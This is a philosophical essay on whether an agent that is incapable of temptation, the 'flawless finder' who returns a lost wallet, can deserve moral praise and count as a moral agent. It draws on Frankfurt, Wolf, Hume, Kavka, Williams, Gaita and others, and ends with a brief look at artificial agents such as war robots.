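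Kane has a better answer. He agrees that the principle is false, since people can be responsible for acts of his second kind even when they had no alternative, but he denies that Frankfurt's example works for self-forming choices. If nothing determines such a choice, Black cannot reliably predict it from any earlier sign. He must either interfere in advance, so that the choice is no longer undetermined, or wait until it has been made and he can no longer prevent it. So Frankfurt has shown that people can be responsible for particular acts without alternatives, but it is still open whether they could be responsible for anything if they had never had an alternative.

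Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, argues that agents who can never do otherwise could not be to blame for anything. His argument doesn't use the principle that Frankfurt attacked. In his example, Henry has promised to feed van Inwagen's cat but spends a week with the President at Camp David instead, and the cat starves. If the cat's death is Henry's fault, there is something he should have done, such as staying at home to feed it. If he should have stayed, then "stay at home" was the right advice to give him, and it was the right advice only if he was able to follow it. So the death is his fault only if he was able to do something other than what he did.

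The relevant occasion may lie far in the past. Van Inwagen describes an ambulance driver on methamphetamine who is sent to 778 Dowling Street but drives to 78 Downing Street, so the patient dies. The driver couldn't have remembered the address by then, but he could have avoided taking the drug.

Van Inwagen also considers a surgeon called Nellie, who would have changed Henry's mind if he had decided to stay at home. Like Black, she never has to act. Because of her, Henry is unable to stay, so van Inwagen denies that he should have stayed. This is hard to accept about a man who cheerfully left a cat to starve. But even if van Inwagen is right about Henry, his argument applies only to fault. A neighbour who feeds the cat does what she should. "Feed the cat" is good advice to her only if she is able to feed it, which she is. The argument does not require that she also be able to let it starve.

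### Two swimmers

A critic may say that Black is a bad model for the flawless finder. Black is outside Jones and does nothing, whereas the finder's own nature both rules out keeping the wallet and leads the finder to return it. In *Asymmetrical freedom* (1980), Susan Wolf defends praise even in this harder case. She argues that people who do right for the right reasons are free in the way responsibility requires, even if something determined them to do it. People who do wrong are responsible only if they could have done otherwise.

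In her later book *Freedom within Reason* (1990), Wolf imagines two women on two beaches. Each sees a child struggling in the water, thinks the child needs her help, and swims out at once. The first woman could have stayed on the beach, but the second could not, because she understood the child's need so clearly and cared about it so much. Wolf sees no reason to praise the second woman less. Rescuers sometimes say "I couldn't just leave him there", and people still think they deserve thanks.

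The asymmetry looks less arbitrary given Wolf's view that both kinds of agent need the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. The second swimmer has this ability and is using it. A wrongdoer isn't using it, so we have to ask whether he has it at all. If he does, he could have done otherwise. Wolf therefore excuses JoJo, the dictator's son, if he never had the ability to see that torture is wrong.

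*Freedom and Reason*, a discussion of Wolf's philosophy, pays particular attention to her question of why anyone would want even to be capable of acting for reasons other than goodness and truth. Huckleberry Finn suggests an answer. It was lucky that he could act against what he *thought* was right, because his moral judgment was wrong. But an agent whose moral judgment is reliable has much less use for that power, and hardly anyone would want the power to betray Jim for its own sake.

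Mayr (2019), in *Alternative possibilities and asymmetry*, defends a limited version of Wolf's view by distinguishing two functions of moral norms. They determine which acts are right, and they guide deliberation, sometimes by forbidding people to treat an act as an option. A good nurse, for example, never treats taking a ring from an unconscious patient's finger as an option. If moral norms require this of her, she can hardly lose praise for complying so fully that she can no longer steal the ring.

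Someone may object that the second swimmer could have done otherwise in one sense, since she would have stayed on the beach if a lifeguard had been closer. Perhaps praise and blame both require an alternative of this kind, and there is no asymmetry. The flawless finder would still meet that requirement. It would have left the wallet alone if the owner had been walking back to pick it up, and it would have kept the money if the owner had told it to. Its conduct varies with the reasons, as the swimmer's does, but never includes theft.

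### Whether God deserves moral praise

Most theologians have described God as perfectly good by nature and unable to do wrong. Believers praise him, but if Campbell is right, this can't be moral praise. Three philosophers of religion have drawn very different conclusions from this problem.

Brian Davies, an English Dominican, agrees in *The Reality of God and the Problem of Evil* (2006) that God's goodness is not moral goodness. He follows Aquinas in thinking of God as the source of everything that exists and of every perfection that creatures have. Such a being isn't a member of the community with a job and obligations, so it makes no sense to say that he behaves well or badly. Like Aristotle's remark that gods don't return deposits, this argument rests on the sort of being God is, not on his freedom from temptation. The flawless finder lives among us and comes across other people's wallets,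 so the argument gives no ground for excluding it.

Thomas Morris wanted to keep more of the ordinary idea. In *Duty and Divine Goodness* (1984), he considered the view that God is good partly because he does his duty, for instance by keeping his promises and telling the truth. But having a duty seems to require being free to neglect it, and God is not free to do that. Morris's solution is that God acts *in accordance with* principles that would be duties for a human being in a similar position but don't bind God as duties. People can rely on God's promises as they would rely on those of someone with a duty to keep them. Kant's holy will similarly meets the standard without needing the command. Morris also thought that God's goodness includes gifts beyond what duty would require of anyone, which leaves room for praise in the usual sense.

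William Rowe argued in *Can God Be Free?* (2004) that a perfect God has very little room to act freely. If God is necessarily perfect in goodness, power and knowledge, then whenever there is a best thing to do, he must do it. Rowe concluded that God does not do it freely, and that it makes little sense to thank him or praise him morally for it. If this world is the best that God could have created, he had no choice about creating it, and believers have no more reason to thank him for it than for being omnipotent, though they could still be in awe of him.

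Rowe's argument works if praise requires the freedom to have done worse, but Wolf denies that it does. Comparing gratitude with awe suggests that she is right. Nobody should thank the sun for warming the garden, both because the sun had no alternative and because it doesn't care about the garden. A father who couldn't bring himself to abandon his sick daughter also had no alternative, in the sense that matters to Rowe, but he stayed for her sake. If she later decided that she owed him no thanks because he loved her too much to leave, she would be making a strange mistake.

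### Freedom in heaven

Christians have traditionally held that the blessed in heaven are free and also cannot sin. Libertarians who believe this have to explain how both can be true. In *Incompatibilism, Sin, and Free Will in Heaven* (2009), Timothy Pawl and Kevin Timpe explain it by *tracing*, as Campbell did for settled characters and van Inwagen did for the ambulance driver. On their account, a saint's free choices during her life gradually shape her character until she sees no reason at all to sin and so can't do it, just as most people already can't torture a stranger for a small sum. This inability is her own because it comes from choices she could have made differently. In heaven she still has many choices, all between good things.

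In Kane's terms, the saint's acts are of the second kind, and her case is coherent on any libertarian theory that allows tracing. Her case refutes the simplest form of the agency claim. Anyone who thinks the blessed are moral agents can't also think that every agent who becomes incapable of struggle stops being a moral agent.

Tracing has awkward consequences. Few people die with characters anywhere near that good, so someone has to finish improving them. If God does most of this, most of a saint's goodness doesn't come from her choices. Infants who die have made no choices to which their goodness could be traced. And after ten thousand years in heaven, everything admirable about a saint's kindness would still depend on what she did in a few decades on earth, most of which she may have forgotten. It seems more natural to say that her kindness is good because of what she now sees and cares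 about.

### An agent that someone made flawless

The tracing reply doesn't work for the flawless finder if someone created it as it is. Unlike the saint, it has no past from which it reformed. Nor does its nature come from itself or from no one, as theologians say God's does. All its goodness comes from a maker who could have made it a thief. This is Kane's charge again, and the libertarian case is strongest here.

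They are right that the flawless finder deserves no credit for becoming good, because it was always good. But the lucky decent finder, with his easy temper and comfortable childhood, didn't do much to become good either, and his parents may deserve some praise for how he turned out. Still, when he walks eleven miles in the sleet to find the owner, the walk and the concern for her are his own. We can admire him for the walk without crediting him for his character, and we can admire what the flawless finder does in the same way.

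A libertarian may object that if a surgeon had secretly installed a swimmer's concern for children the night before the rescue, most people would hesitate to praise her, and the flawless finder's concern also came from outside. But the surgeon's act is troubling partly because he overrode a woman who already had values and gave her a concern she had never examined, whereas the finder's maker overrode nobody. The finder isn't a wanton, and if it can examine its concern for other people, understand the reasons for it and find no reason to give it up, the concern is as much its own as most people's first values are theirs.

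Kane would say that people, unlike the finder, later revise their first values through undetermined choices. But if a person's existing character explains those choices, they don't make her the ultimate source of her will. If nothing explains them, it is partly luck that they went well. Either way, her claim to her goodness isn't obviously better than the flawless finder's claim to its own.

### The freedom to fall

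The British bioethicist John Harris thinks that this dispute matters in practice. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), he criticised proposals to make people morally better with drugs or other direct changes to their emotions. He quoted Milton's God, who says in *Paradise Lost* that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris accepted education and argument, which leave people free to go wrong, but he held that if a treatment made people unable to do wrong, doing right would no longer be a virtue.

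Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson replied with a thought experiment in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine* (2012). They imagined a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and intentions. It ignores petty lies and minor cheating, but when someone is about to do something gravely wrong, such as murder, it changes his intention so that he decides not to go through with it. They argued that people who never form such intentions are as free as they were before, because the machine never changes their intentions. They accepted that it takes freedom away from the people it stops, but thought that preventing murders was worth the loss.

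The God Machine treats everyone as Black treats Jones, intervening only if they would otherwise do what it is meant to prevent. Imagine three sisters who stand to inherit from a disagreeable uncle. Ann would never think of killing him. Beth thinks of it with some pleasure, is ashamed of herself, and drops the idea before the machine has any reason to act. Clare buys poison and is pouring it when the machine changes her mind. None of them could have murdered the uncle. Clare deserves no credit for his survival and a good deal of blame for the poison. But it is hard to see why the machine's presence should detract from Ann's decency or Beth's self-control. Harris is therefore wrong to think that nobody can act virtuously without being free to do wrong. He is right about Clare, because she stopped only when the machine intervened.

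The machine has other drawbacks. Beth can't be certain that she isn't Clare, since a change of heart would feel the same to her whether or not the machine had caused it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have connected free will with personal autonomy and the value of love and friendship, as well as with responsibility, and doubts like Beth's could damage all of these. The machine's builders would also have to decide what is gravely wrong, and they could be mistaken. If the people of Huck's town had built it, it would have sent Jim back. These are good reasons not to build the machine, but they concern surveillance, self-knowledge and the builders' fallibility, and they would apply even if praise had nothing to do with the power to do wrong.

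Harris's complaint about Clare also doesn't apply to the flawless finder. The machine keeps other people safe from Clare, but it doesn't make Clare good, because it leaves Clare's greed and malice as they were and stops them only at the last moment. The flawless finder returns the wallet because it understands what the money means to the owner.

### When the power to do wrong matters

An agent can deserve blame for doing wrong only if it is able to do wrong, and credit for resisting temptation only if it can be tempted.

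None of this makes the power to do wrong necessary for praise in general. The second swimmer deserves praise because she understood what the child needed and went in for that reason. The power to do wrong isn't necessary for moral agency either. A moral agent has to be able to recognise what it owes to others, choose what to do in light of that, and choose differently when the reasons change. The flawless finder can do all this.

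Convinced libertarians, who think free will requires undetermined choices, will still want some in the agent's history. An agent who never does wrong might have made such choices too, for example when it had to choose between returning what it found to the owner and helping a dying neighbour. A libertarian who insists that at least one of the options must have been wicked needs a further argument, because her case for free will requires only that the agent could have chosen either way.

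## Limited goodwill, uncertainty and remorse

Even if the flawless finder acts freely, it may not need morality. On a view that goes back at least to David Hume, people developed moral rules to cope with their own limits, especially their limited concern for strangers, so a being without those limits might not need the rules. But the flawless finder escapes only some of these limits. It cares about other people as much as it should, but it doesn't know everything and may hurt someone by accident.

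### Scarcity and limited generosity

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume explains why people have rules of justice, by which he mainly means rules about property. He thinks that few people love any other single person more than themselves, but that in nearly everyone the kind affections, taken together, outweigh the selfish ones. These affections go mostly to family and friends, however, so a father who would do anything for his children can be almost as bad a neighbour as a man who cares only about himself.

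Possessions make this partiality dangerous, because a thief can enjoy a woman's money as much as she did, and there is never enough money for everyone. Nobody can steal her peace of mind, and someone who injures her body doesn't gain the health she loses. People therefore come to leave one another's possessions alone, each expecting the others to do the same. They don't need to promise this, just as two men can row a boat together without exchanging promises.

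Hume concludes that justice arises only from people's selfishness and "confin'd generosity", together with scarcity. If people were generous enough or goods plentiful enough, justice would be useless. In *Of Justice*, part of a later book on morals, Hume imagines each change separately. In one case, everything is so abundant that nobody bothers to own it, as nobody now owns the air. In the other, goods are as scarce as ever, but everyone cares about everyone else as much as about himself. Hume sees no reason to ask for promises in that case, since a person will help anyway unless helping would hurt him more than it helped the other person. Happily married couples already come close to this. Justice also lapses under extreme scarcity, as when survivors of a shipwreck grab whatever will keep them afloat.

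If everyone were like the flawless finder, wallets might not need owners. Hume thinks the rest of morality would survive, because only justice depends on the shortage. In the land of plenty, he says, "every other social virtue would flourish" and grow tenfold. The flawless finder, however, lives among people who need rules about property, not in either of Hume's imaginary worlds, and the wallet's owner has planned her month around that $200. The finder still has to follow those rules, just as a builder who would never cut corners still has to install fire doors, even though builders' tendency to cut corners is one reason for fire regulations.

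Hume also seems to underestimate the problems scarcity would cause generous people. Suppose two unselfish neighbours share a car. On Tuesday one wants to use it to take his mother to hospital, and the other wants to deliver meals to people who can't leave home. Each would gladly give way to the greater need, but neither knows which is greater, and they could lose the morning trying to decide. A rule about who has the car on Tuesdays would help. It would work much like property, although they would need it because of ignorance rather than selfishness.

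### Hart's truisms and Warnock's limited sympathies

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart extended Hume's list in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He described five "truisms", obvious facts that give people who want to survive together a reason to have certain rules.

- People can easily injure and kill one another.
- They are roughly equal in strength, so nobody can dominate the others for long without help.
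- Their altruism is limited.
- Their resources are limited.
- Their understanding and strength of will are limited.

Hart stresses that these facts could have been different. If human beings had shells that nobody could pierce, there would be much less point in a rule against killing. He places people between angels and devils. Angels would never be tempted to harm one another, so they wouldn't need rules against it, while devils would destroy one another regardless of the harm to themselves, so rules couldn't help. Limited understanding and strength of will explain why people also need punishments. Most people can see that they benefit from rules, but some will break them for a quick gain, and those who obey willingly need protection from exploitation.

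In *The Object of Morality* (1971), the Oxford philosopher G. J. Warnock gave an account of the purpose of morality as a whole that resembles Philippa Foot's view of virtues as correctives. He thought human life is liable to go badly because people have limited resources, information, intelligence, rationality and sympathy. In his view, morality exists to make it go less badly, mainly by countering people's limited sympathy. From this he derived four basic virtues: not harming others, treating them fairly, helping them, and not deceiving them.

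Limited altruism and weakness of will don't apply to the flawless finder, but the rest of Hart's list does. The finder can injure people, it can't make their resources unlimited, and its understanding has limits. Some of the most important limits also belong to the people an agent might harm. A nurse has to be gentle because her patients' skin tears easily, and she would have to be just as gentle if she had never felt impatient. Similarly, a rule against killing would have little point if nobody could be killed, but that doesn't mean the rule depends on anyone wanting to kill. The owner's need for her $200 is a reason to return it, whatever the finder wants.

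Warnock is probably right that morality's most urgent purpose is to make people act as if they cared more about strangers. That explains why people have to teach morality, argue for it and enforce it, but it doesn't follow that someone who already cares about strangers falls outside it. The flawless finder helps others, which Warnock himself lists as a virtue.

### Disputes among angels

James Madison, one of the framers of the American constitution, wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". In *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (1995), Kavka argues that Madison was wrong. Kavka defines a government as a group that claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force in a society and is strong enough to maintain it. His angels are morally perfect but have ordinary human powers of reasoning. Brennan and Freiman, who reject his conclusion in *Why not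 anarchism?* (2022), set out an argument in roughly five steps.

1. Angels may all want to do right and still disagree about what is right. Kavka mentions disagreements about the scope of moral principles, the meaning of moral terms, and the application of principles to particular cases.
2. Most angels may be willing to compromise, but some will value other moral principles more highly than peaceful agreement. These *uncompromisers* accept a settlement only on their own terms.
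3. Uncompromisers do better in disputes with people who compromise, and people tend to adopt strategies that work.
4. Compromise therefore dies out, and the angels end up in permanent conflict.
5. A government can end the conflict. The threat of punishment gives each side a reason to give way, and it assures each side that the other will have to keep to the settlement.

To illustrate what the third and fourth steps require, suppose we give each possible outcome of a dispute an invented score for how far it serves what an angel thinks is right. What she thinks is right need not have anything to do with her own comfort.

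| An angel's strategy | The other compromises | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 5 | 1 |
| Refuse | 8 | 2 |

An angel does better by refusing, whatever the other does, yet each gets only 2 if everyone refuses and 5 if everyone compromises. The decline depends partly on the score of 2. If endless disputes were so damaging that two refusers got 0 each, giving way to a refuser would be the better choice, and refusal would stop spreading once three-quarters of the angels had adopted it. Kavka also considers *avengers*, angels who compromise with others until those others refuse to compromise with them. They correspond to the grudge-bearers in a model by the biologist Richard Dawkins. In a footnote, Kavka allows that refusers and avengers might alternately dominate the population over the very long run.

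Brennan and Freiman doubt that uncompromisers could be angels. They argue that if a good person saw that her neighbours had to create a state to restrain her, she would see this as strong evidence that she was behaving badly. She might agree to private arbitration instead, as baseball players do when they can't agree on a salary with their teams. Kavka had anticipated this suggestion, and argued that some angels would refuse to promise to accept an arbitrator's decision, or would break the promise if something more important was at stake. If someone forced them to comply, he said, the arbitrators would in effect be a government. Brennan and Freiman answer that the same angels would fight for control of the government, or reject the result of an election. They conclude that a state would do no better than arbitration, and that if the two do equally well, people should choose arbitration because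 it doesn't rely on threats. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?* concedes that angels might need a state in bizarre circumstances, for example if a villain had convinced nearly everyone that everyone else was a mass murderer.

Which side is more convincing depends on the dispute. Two angels who disagree about noise from a workshop will surely find a compromise. But suppose they disagree about whether a patient in a coma is already dead, and therefore whether surgeons may take his organs to save other people. An angel who thinks the operation would kill him has a respectable reason not to compromise. But she has the same reason to defy a government that orders the operation, so a state might not solve the problem either. Kavka makes a good case that perfect goodwill doesn't guarantee agreement, but a weaker one that angels would need someone to threaten them.

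For the flawless finder, it matters more that both sides allow for rules. Brennan and Freiman describe a camping trip on which nobody steals, everyone does a fair share of the work, and people help anyone in need. The campers have no leader and no punishments, but they still follow rules, some of them campsite traditions and others agreed in discussion.

Some of these rules would only help people coordinate. Rogers, in *Government Is Not a Necessary Evil*, considers what society would be like if Adam had never sinned. Its members would be innocent but not omniscient, and morality doesn't determine which side of the road they should drive on. Other problems arise because people can't see what others are doing. Brennan and Freiman explain an argument by John Rawls with the example of Virginians who would gladly pay more for hybrid cars if Arizonans did too. Neither group can check on the other,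 so both may hold back.

Brennan and Freiman suggest a contract that could overcome this difficulty without coercion. A project needs $100,000, and each supporter pledges $100. If the pledges fall short, everyone who pledged gets their money back plus a $10 bonus. A supporter who values the project at more than $100 therefore gains whether or not it goes ahead. The bonus would attract selfish people too, but good people could use the contract because it removes the risk of giving money to a project that nobody else supports.

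Two other defences of a state for angels depend on different human limits. Chahboun (2024), in *The moral benefits of coercion*, argues that a state reduces the demands on people's wills and protects those with fewer natural gifts from domination by those with more. The first benefit would matter less to an agent that found it easy to do right, but the second would still matter, because one agent can have power over another without wanting to abuse it. Baxley similarly argues that even "Kantian angels" would need a state to guarantee their external freedom. If these arguments work, they mainly concern the position of people who depend on others' goodwill, however reliable it is.

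### Doubt without temptation

Suppose the wallet contains two driving licences, a husband's and a wife's, and a neighbour says the couple separated last month. The flawless finder doesn't know whose money it is. If it gives the wallet to the husband, it may leave the wife without money for food, and if it gives the wallet to her, it may be helping her take what is his. It might worry all night. To an onlooker, this would look very like the tempted finder arguing with herself, but the flawless finder has no wish to keep the money. Some of what people admire in moral struggle is the care someone takes in working out what to do, and an agent can take that care without being tempted.

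Harman (2019), in *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?*, discusses two cases in which someone means well but lacks an important fact. Evan is a doctor with three medicines. He knows that A will cure his patient but have an unpleasant side effect. Of B and C, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but Evan doesn't know which is which. He should prescribe A, even though he knows that one of the others would be better. Anne gives her sick husband what she has every reason to believe is the cure for his illness, but it is poison. Harman says that what Anne does is objectively wrong but that she isn't to blame, provided that she was responsible in forming her belief. A flawless agent could be in Anne's position, because it could have good motives and still not know that the medicine was poison.

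Anne and Evan know what matters morally but lack other facts. Harman points out that moral questions are also hard in themselves. Even thoughtful people who want to do right can misjudge how much they owe to strangers, how to treat animals, or how to respond when others behave badly. Much wrongdoing therefore has nothing to do with weakness of will. Harman gives the example of a member of a Mafia "family" who kills a shopkeeper for refusing to pay protection money. He has thought about morality and concluded that duties to one's own family come first, and that people who disagree have fallen for a sentimental doctrine of loving everyone. He thinks he is doing the right thing, so he is not giving in to temptation.

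Some philosophers would excuse the killer if he had done his best to form correct moral beliefs. Harman thinks he is fully to blame. He knows he is killing an innocent man for money, and he does so because he cares too little about not killing innocent people. On her view, people are blameworthy for actions that result from caring too little about what matters morally, whether or not they believe it matters. She thinks his moral belief is blameworthy for a similar reason, because in believing that he may kill the shopkeeper, he treats the shopkeeper's life as having little value.

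Harman goes further with the example of Kurt and Louis, who both campaign against same-sex marriage. Kurt sincerely believes that it is wrong. Louis thinks that same-sex couples have a right to marry, but he campaigns for whoever pays him most. A man who loses the right to marry because of them can resent both for their willingness to harm him. He can also resent Kurt for thinking his relationship worth less than other people's. Harman concludes that Kurt is more blameworthy, although only Louis acts against his own judgment. This ranking is open to doubt, since campaigning for money against a right one believes people have seems at least as bad. But the case shows that someone can act badly without ever acting against his conscience.

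Harman's account also limits how ignorant a flawless agent could be. The agent could be mistaken about a medicine, and so about whether it ought to give someone that medicine. But if Harman is right, it couldn't believe what the Mafia man believes, because that belief already involves a lack of concern. This seems right about murder but less convincing about close questions. Two people might care deeply about a dying man and disagree about whether to tell him that his son is in prison. If one of them is wrong, her mistake needn't show that she cares too little. Harman grants that people can try to discover moral truths and fail, even though they have enough evidence to discover them.

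Perhaps perfect moral capacities would prevent even these mistakes, so that the flawless finder would never misjudge a question whose facts it knew. It would also be free of moral incompetence, which Morton, in *Moral Incompetence*, blames for much of the harm done by sincere people with admirable ideals. Even so, two such agents might disagree. *An Alternative to Relativism* describes the view that two people might disagree about morality without either lacking relevant information or reasoning badly, even though moral truth is not relative. If this is possible, some moral doubt would remain however much an agent's motives or information improved.

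### Regret without fault

An agent can also know what to do and still be sorry about it afterwards. In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), the British philosopher Bernard Williams argues that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. If a woman discovers that two of her beliefs can't both be true and decides that one is false, she stops believing it and doesn't miss it. If she can satisfy only one of two desires, the other may persist as regret. Similarly, Williams thinks that when someone can fulfil only one of two duties, the other was still a real duty. It leaves what philosophers now call a *moral remainder*.

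His example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Even if he was right, which is hard to believe, he would be a monster if he slept soundly afterwards because he had made the correct decision. A critic may reply that his regret, however natural, is irrational, because if he did what he ought to have done, there is nothing else he ought to have done. But people often treat the neglected duty as still binding. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend at noon because she stopped to help a man who had collapsed did the right thing. She still owes her friend an explanation, and perhaps a taxi fare if he missed the last bus. It would be odd for her to owe him these if the promise had simply lost its force.

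The flawless finder could be late for the same reason, that it can't be in two places at once, and it would owe the same explanation even if it had been neither tempted nor ignorant.

In *Moral Luck*, first published in 1976, Williams describes a different kind of regret. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Bystanders are horrified too, but he feels something they can't, because he was the one who killed the child. Williams calls this *agent-regret*. Other people will rightly try to comfort the driver by telling him he couldn't have prevented it, but they would think less of him if he accepted this too readily.

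Suppose the flawless finder takes the wallet to the right address and gives it to the owner's brother, who seems honest and promises to pass it on. The brother gambles the money away, and the owner can't pay her rent. The finder made a sensible decision on the evidence it had. But it put the money in her brother's hands, so it would be wrong to regard her trouble as bad news about a stranger. If it cares about her as much as it should, it will go back, tell her what happened, and do what it can to help.

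### Remorse as a discovery

Defenders of the understanding claim need a feeling that teaches something about morality and that only the weak can have. Remorse is the obvious candidate. Raimond Gaita's *Good and Evil: An Absolute Conception* (1991) gives the best-known philosophical account of what remorse teaches. Robert Sparrow has used Gaita's ideas to argue against the possibility of moral machines.

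Gaita describes remorse as a pained, bewildered recognition of what one has done to someone. A murderer may have known all along that murder is wrong, but in remorse he realises what it was to kill this particular man, whose life mattered as nobody else's could. His remorse centres on the victim, not on the rule he broke or the damage to his own character. Gaita imagines the murderer expressing remorse in the terms of philosophical theories. If he cried out in horror that he had broken a social contract, or spoiled his own chances of flourishing, it would sound like a parody.

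If Gaita is right, people can't understand what is terrible about murder unless they understand remorse, but it doesn't follow that they have to feel remorse themselves. Anyone who takes a remorseful murderer seriously can see the horror of murder in his remorse, just as we can see what a child meant to her parents in their grief. If personal guilt were necessary, nobody could fully understand the wrong of murder without having done something like it, and murderers would have an advantage over the rest of us in understanding it.

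One of Gaita's examples also weakens the link between remorse and weakness. He discusses a Dutch woman who sheltered some Jews during the war but asked them to leave because their presence endangered a plot to kill Hitler that she was involved in. The Nazis caught and murdered them, and she later said that Hitler had made a murderess of her. Gaita takes her words seriously without accusing her of a crime. She hadn't given in to fear or greed, and many people would say she did nothing wrong, but she recognised what her decision had meant for the people she sent away. The flawless finder could face a choice like hers and recognise the same thing.

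In *A Common Humanity* (1999), Gaita describes a way of learning about morality that doesn't involve any harm. As a young man he worked in a psychiatric hospital where patients had lived for decades, and many had lost everything that usually earns people respect. He admired a few of the psychiatrists, who spoke of the patients' dignity and worked to improve their treatment. When a nun visited the ward, the way she spoke to the patients, and even the way she held herself, showed Gaita that she regarded them as fully his equals and hers. He saw that he and the psychiatrists had been condescending without realising it. He learned this from her goodness, and although she might have had a long history of failure for all he knew, what he learned didn't depend on it.

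### Mercy and one's own frailty

Martha Nussbaum connects moral understanding with weakness more directly in *Equity and Mercy* (1993). She draws on the Roman philosopher Seneca, for whom mercy is an inclination towards leniency in choosing a punishment. A merciful judge accepts that the offender did wrong, but looks at the whole course of his life, including the obstacles he faced, and sees how a person might come to act as he did. Seneca thought that people become less harsh when they admit their own faults. Every night he went over what he had said and done that day, and forgave himself his faults on condition that he didn't repeat them. He even says that anyone who is now beyond error reached innocence by making mistakes.

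The flawless finder never made such mistakes. If it were a judge, it couldn't look at a thief and remember nearly stealing something itself. It might be strict with him because it couldn't imagine why anyone would find it hard to leave other people's money alone.

Having been through the same thing doesn't reliably make people gentler, though. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, found that people who had endured something could be harsher towards those who failed to. People who had jumped into an icy lake about a week earlier had less compassion for a man who lost his nerve and backed out than people still waiting to jump did. Participants who had coped with bullying were harder on a bullied teenager who turned violent. Perhaps they remembered only that they had managed, and had forgotten how difficult it was. A reformed thief might likewise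 tell a man on trial for theft that she had been just as poor and had stopped stealing.

Weakness can also teach people the wrong lesson. Someone who cheats on his taxes every year gets better at explaining why it isn't really theft. He will probably be lenient with other cheats, but his leniency comes from losing sight of what is wrong with cheating. Seneca's nightly review helped him because he was honest about his faults, and having faults doesn't by itself make a person honest about them.

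Awareness of her own faults can help a judge understand an offender, and may also make her doubt her right to condemn him. A flawless agent lacks that reason for restraint but can have others. It can know that people act under pressures they didn't choose, that it may not have heard the whole story, and that a long sentence may do nobody any good. In the Gospel story of the woman caught in adultery, Jesus says that whoever is without sin should throw the first stone. He lets her go, though Christians believe he was the only person there without sin.

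Nussbaum points to another source of understanding when she compares the merciful judge to the reader of a novel, who follows a character's life closely enough to see how he came to do what he did. Readers of *Crime and Punishment* can sympathize with Raskolnikov without ever having considered murder. Novels might also help an agent that would never consider stealing to sympathize with a thief.

### Knowing how strong temptation is

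C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, attacked the idea that good people don't know what temptation is. "Only those who try to resist temptation know how strong it is", he wrote in *Mere Christianity* (1952). You learn the strength of an enemy army by fighting it, he argued, not by surrendering. A man who gives in after five minutes doesn't know what the temptation would have been like an hour later. Lewis concluded that Christ, who never gave in, is the only man who fully knows what temptation means.

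This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that moral understanding requires failure. The tempted finder, who argued with herself all the way to the owner's door, knows more about the temptation to keep $200 than someone who pocketed it at once. He may know how it feels to avoid the owner's street for a month, but that is knowledge of guilt and doesn't show that he understands temptation better.

Lewis's remark doesn't help the flawless finder, however. His Christ was tempted and resisted, whereas the flawless finder has never been tempted. If the strength of temptation, like that of an army, can be learned only by fighting it, the finder doesn't know how strong temptation is.

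But historians who have never been under fire can know more about an army's strength than most of the soldiers who fought it. The flawless finder could likewise listen to people who have struggled with gambling, drink or envy, notice what helped them, and learn how often people who sincerely mean to stop fail. It could learn that a man is more likely to steal when he is tired and in debt, and that he may despise himself while he does it. Doctors who treat addicts often learn these things without having been addicted. The finder can also draw on its own experience, since it can be exhausted after a long walk, want two things it can't have together, and worry all night about whose money is in a wallet.

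The finder would still not know exactly what it is like to want something badly while judging it wrong to take it, and people who are ashamed of a temptation may reasonably prefer to talk to someone who has had one. But this gap in its knowledge of experience would also be a gap in its understanding of morality only if it left the finder unable to see why stealing is wrong, how much a thief is to blame, or what would help him stop. The finder can learn all of these from other people if it listens carefully and believes them. Fitz-James Stephen thought that sailors in small boats know the ocean better than passengers on a great ship. The sailors do know its storms better, but an oceanographer may know more about its currents, and much of her knowledge began with sailors' reports.

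The understanding claim is therefore too strong. A more modest version is plausible for human beings, who tend to be complacent and often take other people's difficulties seriously only after having similar ones. Remembering their own failures can make up for their lack of attention to others. It is reasonable to want a judge with some experience of weakness, because no judge is flawless and the alternative is usually someone who has forgotten her own faults.

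### A town of flawless agents

A town made up only of flawless agents wouldn't need locks, or police to catch thieves. Its residents wouldn't need self-control in Aristotle's sense or deserve credit for overcoming greed. They would never give in to temptation, so they would have no such lapses to feel guilty about or forgive. Teachers wouldn't have to train children to resist bad impulses. These parts of moral life depend on at least some people being weak. A single flawless agent living among humans would still encounter most of them, since it would have to decide whether to forgive a thief or testify against him.

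Because the residents didn't know everything, they would still need a highway code, timetables for shared cars, and some way to settle an argument about a patient in a coma. They would ask one another for advice and change their minds. A doctor might kill a patient by giving him the wrong medicine because someone at the factory had mislabeled it in good faith. Neither would be to blame, but both would have to live with having helped to cause his death. Promises would also be useful, because a resident planning her week would want to know who was coming on Thursday, even if she trusted everyone completely.

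Other parts of moral life would remain even if the residents knew all the relevant facts. They would help one another, be grateful for help, and grieve when someone died. They would have reason not to hurt one another as long as they could be hurt. They would also regret some choices without wishing they had chosen differently, because they could not always keep a promise to one person while helping another. A woman who missed her friend's wedding to stay with a stranger who was threatening to jump off a bridge would know she had done the right thing, but she would still tell her friend the next morning how sorry she was.

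## Artificial agents without temptation

Some engineers hope to build machines a little like the residents of the imaginary town of flawless agents. A machine has no rent to pay and no use for $200, so it would have no greed to overcome when returning a wallet. If it drove a car, it wouldn't lose its temper with cyclists. If the agency claim is true, such a machine could not be a full moral agent, however well it behaved. Several philosophers agree that machines are not moral agents, but their reasons have little to do with temptation.

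### Robots without anger or fear

Much of the interest in moral machines comes from war. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that fear and hysteria push soldiers towards crimes, and that autonomous weapons need not have either. In *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, DeBaets (2014) says the robots Arkin has in mind would always follow the laws of war and never rape, loot or take revenge on civilians. She thinks that robots that only followed rules would probably not be moral agents in the full sense, though they might still prevent atrocities.

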